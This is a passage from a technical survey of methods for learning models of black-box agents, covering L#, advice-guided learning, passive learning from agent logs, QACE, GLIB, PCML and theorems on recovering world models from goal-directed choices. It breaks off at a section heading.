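Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on published models of bank cards and of programs that implement the network protocols TCP (which carries data across the internet), TLS (which encrypts connections) and SSH (which is used for remote logins). For equivalence queries, they used a testing tool that they configured to look for up to ten extra states. One of the SSH programs, BitVise, has 13 inputs, so covering ten extra states exhaustively would multiply the number of tests by 13^10, or about 138 billion. They ran the tool in random mode for this reason.

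The table gives averages over 100 runs for a version of L# that uses adaptive distinguishing sequences. Each query or test is one input sequence from the starting state.

| System | States | Inputs | Queries for learning | Tests for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maestro bank card | 6 | 14 | 163 | 224 |
| TCP client in Linux | 15 | 10 | 336 | 2,843 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 client (TLS) | 15 | 12 | 249 | 132,530 |
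| OpenSSH (SSH) | 31 | 22 | 1,665 | 86,106 |
| TCP server in Linux | 57 | 12 | 2,515 | 41,525 |
| BitVise (SSH) | 66 | 13 | 2,404 | 146,436 |

Learning in these systems took only one to four queries for each combination of a state and an input. Almost all the effort went into the search for counterexamples, which made up 98% of the input sequences for BitVise. As a result, L# and three competing algorithms performed about equally well when Vaandrager and colleagues included that search in the count.

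The number of states is also a poor guide to how many tests are needed. The TCP client and the GnuTLS client both have 15 states, but the GnuTLS client took 47 times as many tests. Some of its behaviour probably appears only after input sequences that random tests seldom produce, as with the lock.

These experiments had an advantage over work in the field because the researchers already had the correct models. The random mode generates tests without end, so a learner without the correct model would also have to decide when to stop. Vaandrager and colleagues cite a study of 202 software components at ASML, which makes chip-production machines. The learning program derived models for 134 of them within the time limit, and the main obstacle was again checking the guesses.

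### Learning with advice

If checking guesses is the expensive part, it helps to reject bad ones before testing them. Fica and Otop do this with advice, which consists of rules that the user knows to be true of the system. For example, closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once, so the user can write the rule that "close, close" may be replaced by "close". Their program uses such rules in two ways:

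- Before asking a membership query, it simplifies the input sequence with the rules and checks whether it already has the response to an equivalent sequence.
- Before asking an equivalence query, it checks the guess against the rules. If the guess predicts different responses to two sequences that the rules treat as equal, one of the two must be a counterexample, and a single membership query shows which.

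The savings depend on how informative the advice is. In one test, Fica and Otop combined two independent machines with 26 states each into a system with 676 states. Advice that the order of inputs to different machines doesn't matter reduced membership queries from 1,543,634 to 591,684 and equivalence queries from 168 to 2. Advice about a single repeatable action saved much less, averaging 15% of equivalence queries and 5% of membership queries over 100 random machines. In 16 of these cases, membership queries rose because some counterexamples are less informative than others.

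All of these were artificial machines, and the advice was correct by construction. Wrong advice can prevent the program from ever finding the right model. Correct advice can show that a guess is wrong but not that it is right, so a teacher or a set of tests must still check the final model. In the 676-state system, the remaining two equivalence queries could still take a lot of work to answer.

### Models from recorded runs

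A passive program can construct a finite-state model from records of an agent's runs alone. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the program arranges the recorded runs in a tree and repeatedly merges states that the records don't show to be different.

If no recorded run of the one-button device is longer than two presses, the passive program merges the states after one and two presses and returns the same wrong two-state model that L* guessed first. L* later corrected this mistake using a counterexample, which the passive program cannot request.

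In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) apply passive learning to HackingBuddyGPT, an AI agent that uses a language model to look for security holes in computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computers' replies into broader categories, and a learning algorithm called Alergia turned the sorted runs into a model for each machine. The models give the probability of each next step, since the agent doesn't always act the same way.

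One model showed that the agent often failed to use what it had found. After discovering that it could run any command with administrator rights, it took over the computer immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. A reader going through the runs one by one could miss this pattern. But ATLAS's models summarise recorded runs without questioning the agent, so they can't show what it would have done if, for example, the computer had refused the command.

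Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the models to guide a much smaller language model. The smaller model took over a computer in 1 of 60 attempts without help, and in 23 of 60 with a suggestion from the learned model at every step. The models therefore contain useful information about how to break into these particular computers. The experiment didn't test how well they predict the original agent's behaviour in new runs, so it doesn't measure identification accuracy.

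### Whether a black-box agent can have a teacher

The simulator interface of Verma and colleagues' delivery robot returns only the results of plans, so it can't evaluate a proposed model of the robot. Researchers who work with planning agents can therefore object that Angluin's teacher doesn't exist for a black-box agent, and that bounds that count each equivalence query as one step are a poor guide to the work actually required.

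The objection is correct about the teacher, and the protocol experiments support its point about the effort required. The method is still usable, because L* and L# work with tests in place of a teacher and have recovered models of real software. But with tests alone, the learner can't be certain when to stop unless they know an upper limit on the number of states and can run all the tests needed.

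The Agent Interrogation Algorithm can stop without an equivalence query because it assumes that the agent's rules fit the STRIPS form and the user's vocabulary. If they don't, the algorithm may stop with a wrong model, just as a learner may when its limit on the number of states is too low.

For most planning agents, the number of states is a bigger problem for L# than the missing teacher. Ten facts that can each be true or false give up to 1,024 states. With five actions, L# would need more than 4,000 queries just to try each action once in each state. A STRIPS model of the same agent has 100 slots, and the interrogation algorithm typically needs about one query per slot. The algorithm needs fewer queries because it assumes that an action follows the same rule in every state, while L# has to learn each state separately.

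L# has the advantage when the agent's behaviour depends on something that the user's vocabulary leaves out, such as battery charge. Suppose a robot's battery lasts for two lifts, so the robot fails the third and then recharges. L# would model the robot as a machine with three states, like the device with the lamp, and would need only a few queries to find them. The model would correctly predict which lifts fail, but the user would still have to work out that the three states represent the battery's charge.

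## Agents whose actions have random outcomes

Some failures are random. A gripper may hold a can on one attempt and drop it on the next, from exactly the same state. The methods described so far discard a candidate model as soon as it contradicts one response, which doesn't work if the same query can produce different responses.

The café robot of Verma and colleagues has a capability called pick-item. The robot can use it if it is at the item's location, its arm is empty and its battery has charge. One of three things then happens:

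| Probability | Outcome of pick-item |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | the robot holds the item |
| 0.2 | the battery loses its charge |
| 0.1 | nothing changes |

One drained battery is still enough to refute a model in which picking up always works. But if two candidates agree on the possible outcomes and differ only in the probability of success, 0.7 in the first and 0.5 in the second, no response can eliminate either, because both allow every response the robot can give. Responses only shift the odds between them. A success is 1.4 times as likely under the first candidate, and a failure is 1.67 times as likely under the second. If the true value is 0.7, each attempt favours the first candidate by 0.12 bits on average, so the questioner needs about 36 attempts to reach odds of 20 to 1.

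### How often to repeat a query

Rare outcomes can also go unseen, just as rare errors can in random tests of a guessed model. The probability that an outcome with probability *p* never occurs in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)^n

The questioner therefore has a 59% chance of not seeing the robot's 10% outcome in five runs. The questioner needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an outcome with a small probability *p*, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*p* runs.

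| Probability of the outcome | Unseen in 5 runs | Unseen in 25 runs | Unseen in 50 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.4% | 0.001% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 299 |

Measuring a probability takes longer than noticing that an outcome exists. To estimate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the questioner needs about

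1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

runs. For a success rate of 0.7 and a margin of 0.05, this is about 320. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 1,300.

### QACE: possible outcomes first, probabilities second

A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidate models. Verma and colleagues' program QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) avoids having to choose among them all at once by first learning each capability's preconditions and possible outcomes without the probabilities. For this step it uses the same three variants per slot as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. It then estimates each outcome's probability by dividing the number of times the outcome occurred by the number of times the capability ran. If the robot ran pick-item 50 times and drained its battery in nine of those runs, QACE would give that outcome a probability of 0.18.

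In the first phase, one observation can still show a lot. If the battery drains once, draining is a possible outcome. Preconditions are also easy to learn, because in QACE's models chance affects what a capability does but never whether the agent can start it. For example, if the robot picks up a can once in the dark, light is not a precondition for picking up cans.

This reasoning requires an interface that reports separately when an action fails to start. If the questioner saw only the final state, an attempt that changed nothing would look like a missing precondition. Repeating the query would help, since the probability of five such attempts in a row is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

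### Policy simulation queries

A fixed plan is a poor query for an agent whose actions have random outcomes. If the plan is to pick up a can, drive to the dishwasher and put the can in, a robot that fails to pick up the can still drives off without it. QACE therefore sends a policy, which assigns a capability to each state the robot may reach. In Verma and colleagues' example, the robot should pick up an item if one is on the table and its arm is empty, move to the dishwasher if it is holding an item elsewhere, and put the item in once it gets there. Under this policy, the robot tries again whenever an attempt changes nothing. It ends up holding a given item with probability 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, and otherwise its battery runs out first.

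A policy simulation query has five parts:

⟨s, π, G, α, η⟩

Here *s* is the starting state, π the policy, *G* a condition that ends a run, α the maximum number of steps in a run, and η the number of runs. Without the step limit, a policy that retries could run forever. The response shows whether the agent met *G* in at least one run, and lists every step of every run with the states before and after it.

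Verma and colleagues set η to 5 in their experiments. Five runs alone would miss many rare outcomes, but QACE tests a capability again whenever it works on another of that capability's slots. They calculate that each capability gets at least 2 × F × η runs, where *F* is the number of facts. Pick-item has five facts, so it gets at least 50 runs. Fifty runs would reduce the chance of missing the 10% outcome from 59% to 0.5%, but would still miss an outcome with a probability of 1% about 61% of the time. A success rate of 0.7 would also have a margin of error of about 0.13, so the learned model would give only a rough idea of how reliable the robot is. The number of useful runs may be lower, since attempts that fail at the start give no information about outcomes.

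### Finding a policy that separates two variants

QACE again has a planner simulate two variants side by side, but this planner handles non-deterministic problems, where an action has a list of possible outcomes without probabilities. Both copies of the facts always receive the same outcome, because otherwise chance alone could make them differ, for instance if the robot grasped the can in one copy and not in the other.

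The planner looks for a strong solution, a policy that leads to a disagreement between the variants whichever outcomes occur. A weak solution might lead to one, and a strong cyclic solution does so as long as every possible outcome eventually occurs. Verma and colleagues state that two variants that differ in one slot always have a strong solution, but their proof sketch covers only the last step of the policy, and earlier steps can go wrong. Suppose the program is testing what happens when the robot puts an item down, and the robot's arm is empty. The robot first has to pick something up, and if this drains the battery, it can't try again. No policy can rule this out, so the program needs a starting state in which the robot is already holding something.

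QACE collects such states by exploring. Once it knows a capability's preconditions and at least one of its effects, it runs the capability only where those preconditions hold, so it doesn't waste simulator time on runs that fail to start. In the worst case, finding a usable state takes time exponential in the size of the problem, but Verma and colleagues report that it was much faster in their experiments.

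### What QACE guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems, the first about the model before QACE adds probabilities. If the user's vocabulary contains exactly the facts in the agent's true model, the learned model is sound (it allows only transitions the agent can make) and complete (it allows all of them). If the vocabulary lacks some of those facts, the learned model is still sound but may not be complete. The completeness result relies on every possible effect occurring in some run, which a finite number of runs can make likely but never certain.

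According to the second theorem, the learned probabilities converge to the true ones as η goes to infinity, provided that the effects of each capability are identifiable. A capability's effects are identifiable if there is at least one state from which every outcome leads to a visibly different result. The effects of pick-item are identifiable because holding the item, having a flat battery and no change all look different from one another.

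Suppose a robot spills coffee on 20% of its runs. If the cup is already empty, a spill looks the same as a clean run. A questioner who started half of the runs with an empty cup and counted them all would estimate the probability of a spill at 10%. The proof therefore counts only runs from states in which the outcomes look different.

QACE also needs accurate observations, because it accepts an effect after one observation. If a camera misread the state of a door in 5% of runs, 50 runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one misreading. The model would then include a door that sometimes moves by itself. A more recent program, OHCAM, learns action models from few interactions and tolerates noisy observations, according to *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026).

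### Measuring the error of a probabilistic model

The measure by which Verma and colleagues compare predicted probabilities is called variational distance. For a learned model *M*, the true model *T* and a set *D* of test transitions drawn from *T*, each consisting of a state *s*, a capability *c* and the resulting state *s′*, it is

δ(T, M) = (1/|D|) Σ |P_T(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|

A distance of zero means the models agree on every test transition. The table gives the expected distance for two wrong models of pick-item.

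| Model | Holds item | Battery drained | No change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All outcomes, inaccurate probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| One outcome missing | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 |

The model that leaves out an outcome gets the better score because rare transitions make up little of the test set. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a model covers rare events, which may be the events a user worries about most.

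### The comparison with GLIB

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents.

| Agent | Facts | Capabilities | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café server robot | 5 | 4 | picking up an item may fail or drain the battery |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | handling a delicate box may destroy it |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | driving may cause a flat tyre |
| First responder robot | 13 | 10 | victims recover with different probabilities in different places |
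| Elevator control agent | 12 | 10 | moving between elevators on the same floor may fail |

The café robot's simulator represents each object by its coordinates and orientation, which QACE had to translate into the user's five facts. The learned models nearly matched the true ones for all five agents, with a variational distance of about zero. The number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts times the number of capabilities.

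The program used for comparison comes from research on robots that explore by themselves. In *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020), a robot sets itself goals that it has never reached, such as being in the same place as a key, and pairs each goal with an action to try once it reaches the goal. The robot plans with the model it has learned so far, which is often wrong. For example, it may plan to pick up a blue object and fail because a purple one is on top. It then learns that it can only pick up objects with nothing on them. If it tries several goals and can't find a plan for any of them, it takes a random action.

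Verma and colleagues turned GLIB into an assessment method by having an outside program choose the goals. They trained both methods on one small problem per agent, with at most seven objects, and tested them on problems with twice as many. Each method had four hours per run and 30 runs per agent. The café robot's planning software did not work with GLIB, so the comparison covers the other four agents.

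GLIB has a grounded version, whose goals name particular objects, and a lifted version, whose goals use general terms. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that the grounded version took to reach its final level of error. On the more complex agents, the lifted version spent so long choosing goals that it ran out of time after few samples. QACE also finished sooner on three of the four agents.

The exception was the warehouse robot, where GLIB did slightly better. Verma and colleagues say this is because the robot has only two capabilities, one of them deterministic, so a few observations are enough. However, their appendix lists four capabilities for it. The driving agent does have two, and one of them, changing a tyre, always works, so the explanation fits that agent better.

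GLIB's poor results in the four-hour experiment don't contradict Chitnis and colleagues' proof that its model converges to the true one with probability 1 under certain assumptions, because the proof allows unlimited time. Verma and colleagues found that when the grounded version of GLIB learned a wrong model, it often kept making and following the same plan. Repeating an action from a familiar state lets a questioner discover rare outcomes and measure their probabilities, but GLIB's preference for new goals does little to encourage such repetition.

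The experiment favoured QACE because the four agents' true models had the form it assumes, with one set of preconditions per capability, whereas GLIB can learn several rules for the same action. GLIB's flexibility also ruled out the usual variational distance, so Verma and colleagues drew 3,500 test transitions, had each learned model generate one random outcome for each, and counted the mismatches. These scores are harder to interpret because a wrong model can score better than the true one. A perfect model of pick-item would fail to match 46% of the time, because it and the robot draw their outcomes independently, while a model in which the robot always gets the item would fail only 30% of the time. The difference in the number of samples is too large for this to explain, but small gaps such as the one for the warehouse robot may mean little.

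### PCML: goals in place of named actions

QACE needs a list of the agent's capabilities. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that discovers the capabilities from an initial set of observations, then learns their probabilities through hierarchical questioning. PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), by Bramblett and colleagues, doesn't need the list either, and it allows conditions that use logical operators other than "and".

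In PCML, a capability is a goal that the agent can sometimes achieve, such as "location 1 is clean". As in the earlier work on discovering capabilities, the program starts from recorded changes in the facts, but it treats each change as a possible goal and extends it to other objects of the same type. The agent then pursues a goal in its own way, so the learned model also covers side effects. In one example, a robot has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. If someone asks it to clean location 1, there are three possible results:

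| Probability | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | location clean, battery flat |
| 0.25 | location clean, robot at the charger |
| 0.25 | location not clean, battery flat |

The robot succeeds 75% of the time, but 75% of attempts also leave it with a flat battery.

### Two models that bound all the others

PCML keeps two complete models that enclose all the candidates, instead of testing three variants of a slot. For each capability, it groups the states it has tried by the set of outcomes it has seen in each. The pessimistic model applies a group's rule only to the states in that group. The optimistic model applies it to every state that doesn't belong to another group.

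Suppose three true-or-false facts matter for cleaning, which gives eight states. The robot has sometimes succeeded in two of them, nothing ever happened in a third, and the other five are untried. The pessimistic model predicts possible success in the first two states and makes no prediction for the untried ones. The optimistic model predicts possible success in every state except the one where nothing happened. The two models differ on the five untried states, so those are worth testing. Each new result reduces the difference, and any candidate model that fits all the observations lies between the two.

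Random outcomes can cause PCML to separate states that follow the same rule. Suppose that two states share a rule that includes an outcome with a probability of 2%. After 25 runs from each, there is a 48% chance that the outcome has appeared in only one state, and PCML then puts the states in different groups. If it has appeared in neither, both models leave it out, so they can agree and still be wrong. Bramblett and colleagues' proof that the models match the agent assumes that every possible effect of every capability has occurred in every state, and that the vocabulary can express the agent's true model.

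Allowing any combination of "and" and "or" also removes the shortcut that makes STRIPS models quick to learn. PCML returns the pessimistic model, which gives no information about states that the agent has not been tested in. PCML therefore has much the same difficulty as L#, which learns every state separately.

### Building test tasks by tree search

PCML's queries also consist of a starting state, a policy and a number of runs. The program finds a policy using Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of capabilities, which the program simulates under both models. It scores the branch by the total variation distance between the predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the pessimistic model predicts no change and the optimistic one predicts a 75% chance of a clean floor and a 25% chance of no change, the distance is ½ × (0.75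 + 0.75) = 0.75.

There are too many sequences to simulate them all, so the program chooses the next capability *c* in state *s* by the highest value of

Q(s, c) + √2 × √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

*Q* is the estimated value of the branch, *N(s)* is the number of visits to the state, and *N(s, c)* is the number of times the program has tried *c* there. The second term is large for branches that the program has rarely tried. After 100 visits, a branch with a value of 0.3 and ten tries scores 1.26, while one with a value of 0.5 and 50 tries scores 0.93, so the program explores the first. It repeats this 1,000 times and extracts the best policy, which the agent then carries out 25 times.

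Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of the program. PCML-E tracks the full probability distributions. PCML-S follows individual sampled states and gives a reward when it reaches a state that is possible under only one of the two models. After each query, the program usually starts the next one from a state where the last query ended, favoring states it has seldom visited. It stops after 20 queries in a row without new information, or when time runs out.

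### Results with language models and other agents

Three of the test agents used language models to choose their actions. One moved through a small grid with locked doors and lava, another was a simulated robot arm based on the SayCan system, and a third stacked blocks after looking at pictures of them. The others were a kitchen agent trained by reinforcement learning and several agents that used the LAO* planning algorithm. Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with random exploration, which built its models in the same way but chose sequences of 30 capabilities at random.

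| Agent | Decisions made by | PCML compared with random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini | about 60% lower error (PCML-S) |
| Overcooked kitchen | reinforcement learning | 60% lower error (PCML-E) |
| SayCan robot arm | Llama-3.1-8B | about 20% lower error (PCML-S) |
| Blocksworld | LAO* | random exploration needed 19 times as many executions for the same error |
| Blocksworld in pictures | Phi-4-multimodal | faster at first, then levelled off |

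Choosing queries helped least with the most erratic agents. PCML can design a test to distinguish its two models, but an agent that rarely does what it is asked may never reach the state where the models differ.

The learned models revealed limits that a user could hardly have guessed from the agents' instructions. The MiniGrid agent reached the north-west part of the grid in 10% of attempts, and tended to pick up a key and open a door that it didn't need. It fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started close to the key. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one about 6% of the time. In 40% of attempts it picked up the whole tower, and its object detector often confused the two blocks when they were close together.

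The error figures need some caution. The true models of these agents are unknown, so Bramblett and colleagues compared the learned models' predictions with 1,000 further episodes of agent behaviour. Unlike QACE's measure, theirs also penalises outcomes that only the learned model produces. But before scoring the models, they removed every rule under which the agent fails to achieve its goal, although a user also needs to know when an agent is sure to fail. They ran the MiniGrid, SayCan and kitchen experiments only five times each. They also didn't compare PCML with QACE, so PCML's gain over random exploration doesn't show whether it uses its queries better than QACE does.

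The models don't transfer to new objects or places either. When Bramblett and colleagues replaced particular objects with general terms, as QACE does, the error rose sharply. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not others, even where the connections between the quarters were the same.

PCML also learns some of an agent's preferences. When asked to place block A, one LAO* agent always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B. The learned model correctly predicts this, but it doesn't show whether the agent is unable to use B when C is clear or merely breaks ties in favour of C. Bramblett and colleagues leave open the general problem of telling preferences from constraints. In this case, a questioner could tell them apart by making "A is on B" the goal and seeing whether the agent achieves it.

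## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices between goals

PCML gives an agent a goal and records what the agent does. A questioner can also give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and record only which way it picks. A competent agent picks the way that is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence about how the world works. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) uses such choices to recover the probability of each result of each action.

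*General agents contain world models* compares the method with two older ones, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. In this method, the questioner sets the goal, observes the behaviour and infers the world model. This doesn't fully remove the ambiguity between rewards and ways of planning, because the questioner still has to assume that the agent pursues its goals competently.

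### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states. Action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), called a transition probability. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is any estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

A goal-conditioned agent chooses its next action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of conditions, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's depth, so "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or", and its depth is the depth of its longest sequence.

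The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to a maximum depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Finding the switch point

Suppose a door sticks, and a robot that pushes it gets it open with probability 0.7. The questioner doesn't know this number and offers the robot a choice:

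- flash a light, then push the closed door ten times and get it open at most *k* times; or
- beep, then push the closed door ten times and get it open more than *k* times.

The robot can close the door between attempts, and there is no time limit. Its first action commits it to one branch. The best choice depends on how likely each count is:

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first action |
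|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | beep |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | beep |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | flash |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | flash |

The questioner raises *k* until the robot switches from beeping to flashing. A perfect planner switches at *k* = 7, the median number of openings. The algorithm subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts in the goal, the robot would switch at 70, giving an estimate of 0.695.

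The questioner needs only the robot's first action, so the robot doesn't have to push the door. Repeated trials would take about 320 runs for a margin of 0.05, but here the robot has already gained the experience, and the questioner only has to find out what it learned.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two branches are almost equally good. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to switch at exactly 7, while with δ = 0.5 it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. At *k* = 5, an agent that flashed would succeed 15% of the time, far below half of the 85% it would get by beeping.

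### The error bound

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* applies to any agent that chooses its actions without randomness and has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. Let P be the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal. The first covers reaching the state and acting there, and the second covers the result. The choice of first action adds one more condition, so *N* attempts give a goal of depth 2N + 1. For the door, the bound works out as follows.

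| Maximum depth | Attempts | Error bound, δ = 0.1 | Error bound, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.065 |

Depth matters more than the failure rate in this table. Even an agent that maintained only a tenth of the best success rate up to depth 2,001 would have to encode the door's probability to within 0.046. When the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

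The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door came off its hinges in 1% of attempts, the bound for 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 would be 0.0105, slightly more than the probability of 0.01. The agent could then treat the accident as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

### The cost of one transition and of a whole environment

Trying every value of *k* in turn takes up to 100 queries for a goal with 100 attempts. Richens and colleagues point out that the questioner can repeatedly halve the search range, which takes seven queries. This works even if an imperfect agent switches its choice several times near the median, because the proof requires only two neighbouring values of *k* between which the choice switches.

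A whole environment has a transition for every combination of state, action and next state. The number of queries therefore grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states:

| Environment | States | Actions | Transitions | Queries by halving, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment in the paper | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Café robot, 5 facts | 32 | 4 | 4,096 | about 29,000 |
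| Ten facts | 1,024 | 5 | 5.2 million | about 37 million |

Each additional fact quadruples the number of transitions, and the method, like L# and PCML, has to learn every state separately.

### An experiment with agents that break the assumptions

The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's failure rate for every goal, so a single goal at which the agent always fails makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that were competent only on average. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most five possible results for each action in each state. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

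The questioner used a simpler algorithm, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the door, the robot would choose between ten openings and *k* failures in a row. Ten openings have a probability of 0.7^10 = 0.028, which is lower than that of two failures (0.09) but higher than that of three (0.027). The robot therefore switches to the openings when *k* reaches three. Taking the midpoint between two and three, and solving P^10 = (1 − P)^2.5, gives an estimate of 0.72.

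At every level of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error:

| Random steps in training | Average error, 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals soon stopped reducing the error, but more training continued to reduce it. The limit was probably the agents' own knowledge. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03.

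These agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from their training data. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from the agents' choices alone. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents trained without an explicit model must also contain a model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate. This version also covers agents that choose at random, by using how often the agent takes each branch. Under the weaker assumption, the average failure rate remains in the error bound however deep the goals are, because an agent that does well on average may know nothing about a few transitions, and deeper goals can't make up for that.

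### From competence to a recoverable model

The argument for the theorem has four steps:

1. The agent comes close to the best possible success rate on deep goals that offer two branches.
2. It can do so only if it avoids the worse branch whenever one branch is clearly better.
3. Which branch is better depends only on *k*, the number of attempts and one transition probability. The value of *k* at which the agent switches therefore gives an estimate of that probability.
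4. The same holds for every transition, so the agent's choices determine a model that can simulate the whole environment.

The third step assumes that the agent can return to the same state any number of times. If it could get stuck on the way back, its choice would also depend on that risk. The theorem therefore excludes environments in which an action does permanent damage, such as a warehouse where a robot can destroy a box.

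The second step fails for an agent that chooses at random and has too high a failure rate. Suppose the door robot tosses a coin to pick a branch and then pursues it perfectly. The probabilities of the two branches add up to 1, so it succeeds half of the time, which is at least half of the best success rate. It has δ = 0.5 on these goals, yet its choices give no information about the door. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to random choices but requires δ to be below 0.5. With this extension, the bound for the door with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 rises from 0.048 to about 0.074.

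The first step also needs an estimate of the agent's failure rate, which is hard to get because the questioner can't calculate how well the best possible agent would do without the transition probabilities that the method is supposed to reveal. Richens and colleagues offer another reading that avoids this problem. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own beliefs, the same algorithm recovers those beliefs with the same error bound. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens 90% of the time would switch at 9 instead of 7. The questioner would learn what the robot expects, but would need other evidence to know whether the robot is right.

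### Whether an implicit model is a model

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents can't be model-free, because any agent that is competent at enough deep goals must have learned the transition probabilities in some form. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of the world, because an agent can keep observing the world directly. Many successful agents since then have learned to act without building an explicit model.

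One can object that this form may be very thin. Suppose the door robot doesn't plan and, like the delivery robot with its table of routes, only looks up the right first action for each value of *k*. The questioner recovers the same estimate from this robot as from one that plans. By the paper's definition, both contain a world model, because the information is in their policies. But the table robot never predicts what the door will do. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, so "contain" in the title describes the result better than "need". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* takes a middle position, treating acting and modelling as distinct abilities that both rely on knowledge of the world.

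The proof uses only a small set of goals, so for 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts, a table with about 200,000 entries would be enough. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, and a defender could reply that no real table could be large enough to cover them. That reply works only for agents that handle a much wider range of goals than the proof uses.

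The distinction matters when a robot gets a new kind of goal. If the robot relies on a table, the table has no entry for that goal, just as the delivery robot had no route around the closed bridge.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts world models from the Q-values of agents trained without an explicit model. Q-values are an agent's estimates of the long-term value of each action. One agent controlled a simulated arm called Reacher and had trained to reach only four positions. Across networks of different sizes, better agents had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between the agent's performance and the model's error. Policies trained inside the more accurate models also did better on goals new to the original agent. This supports the idea that competence and implicit knowledge go together, but the method needs the agent's Q-values, which an outside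 questioner usually can't see.

### One-step goals and hidden states

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. If the goal is to have the door open after the next action, a robot's choice to push rather than pull shows only that pushing works at least as often as pulling. The probabilities of success could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices between one-step goals place no limit on any single transition probability.

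Hidden facts are a more practical problem. Suppose a robot tries to lift sealed crates and succeeds half the time. In one world, every lift has a 50% chance of success. In another, half the crates are light and always rise, while the others are too heavy to move. If each attempt uses a new crate, both worlds give the same counts, and a perfect agent makes the same choices in both. Nayebi explains that a low failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a questioner can recover the underlying probabilities. He proves the weaker result that a competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. Cifuentes recovers a model under partial observability, but according to Nayebi this requires goals that are fully observed.

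Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities generally don't determine whether a door that opened when the robot pushed would have opened on that same occasion if the robot had pulled. They give only how often the door opens if the robot pushes and how often it opens if the robot pulls.

### Certifying one transition at a time

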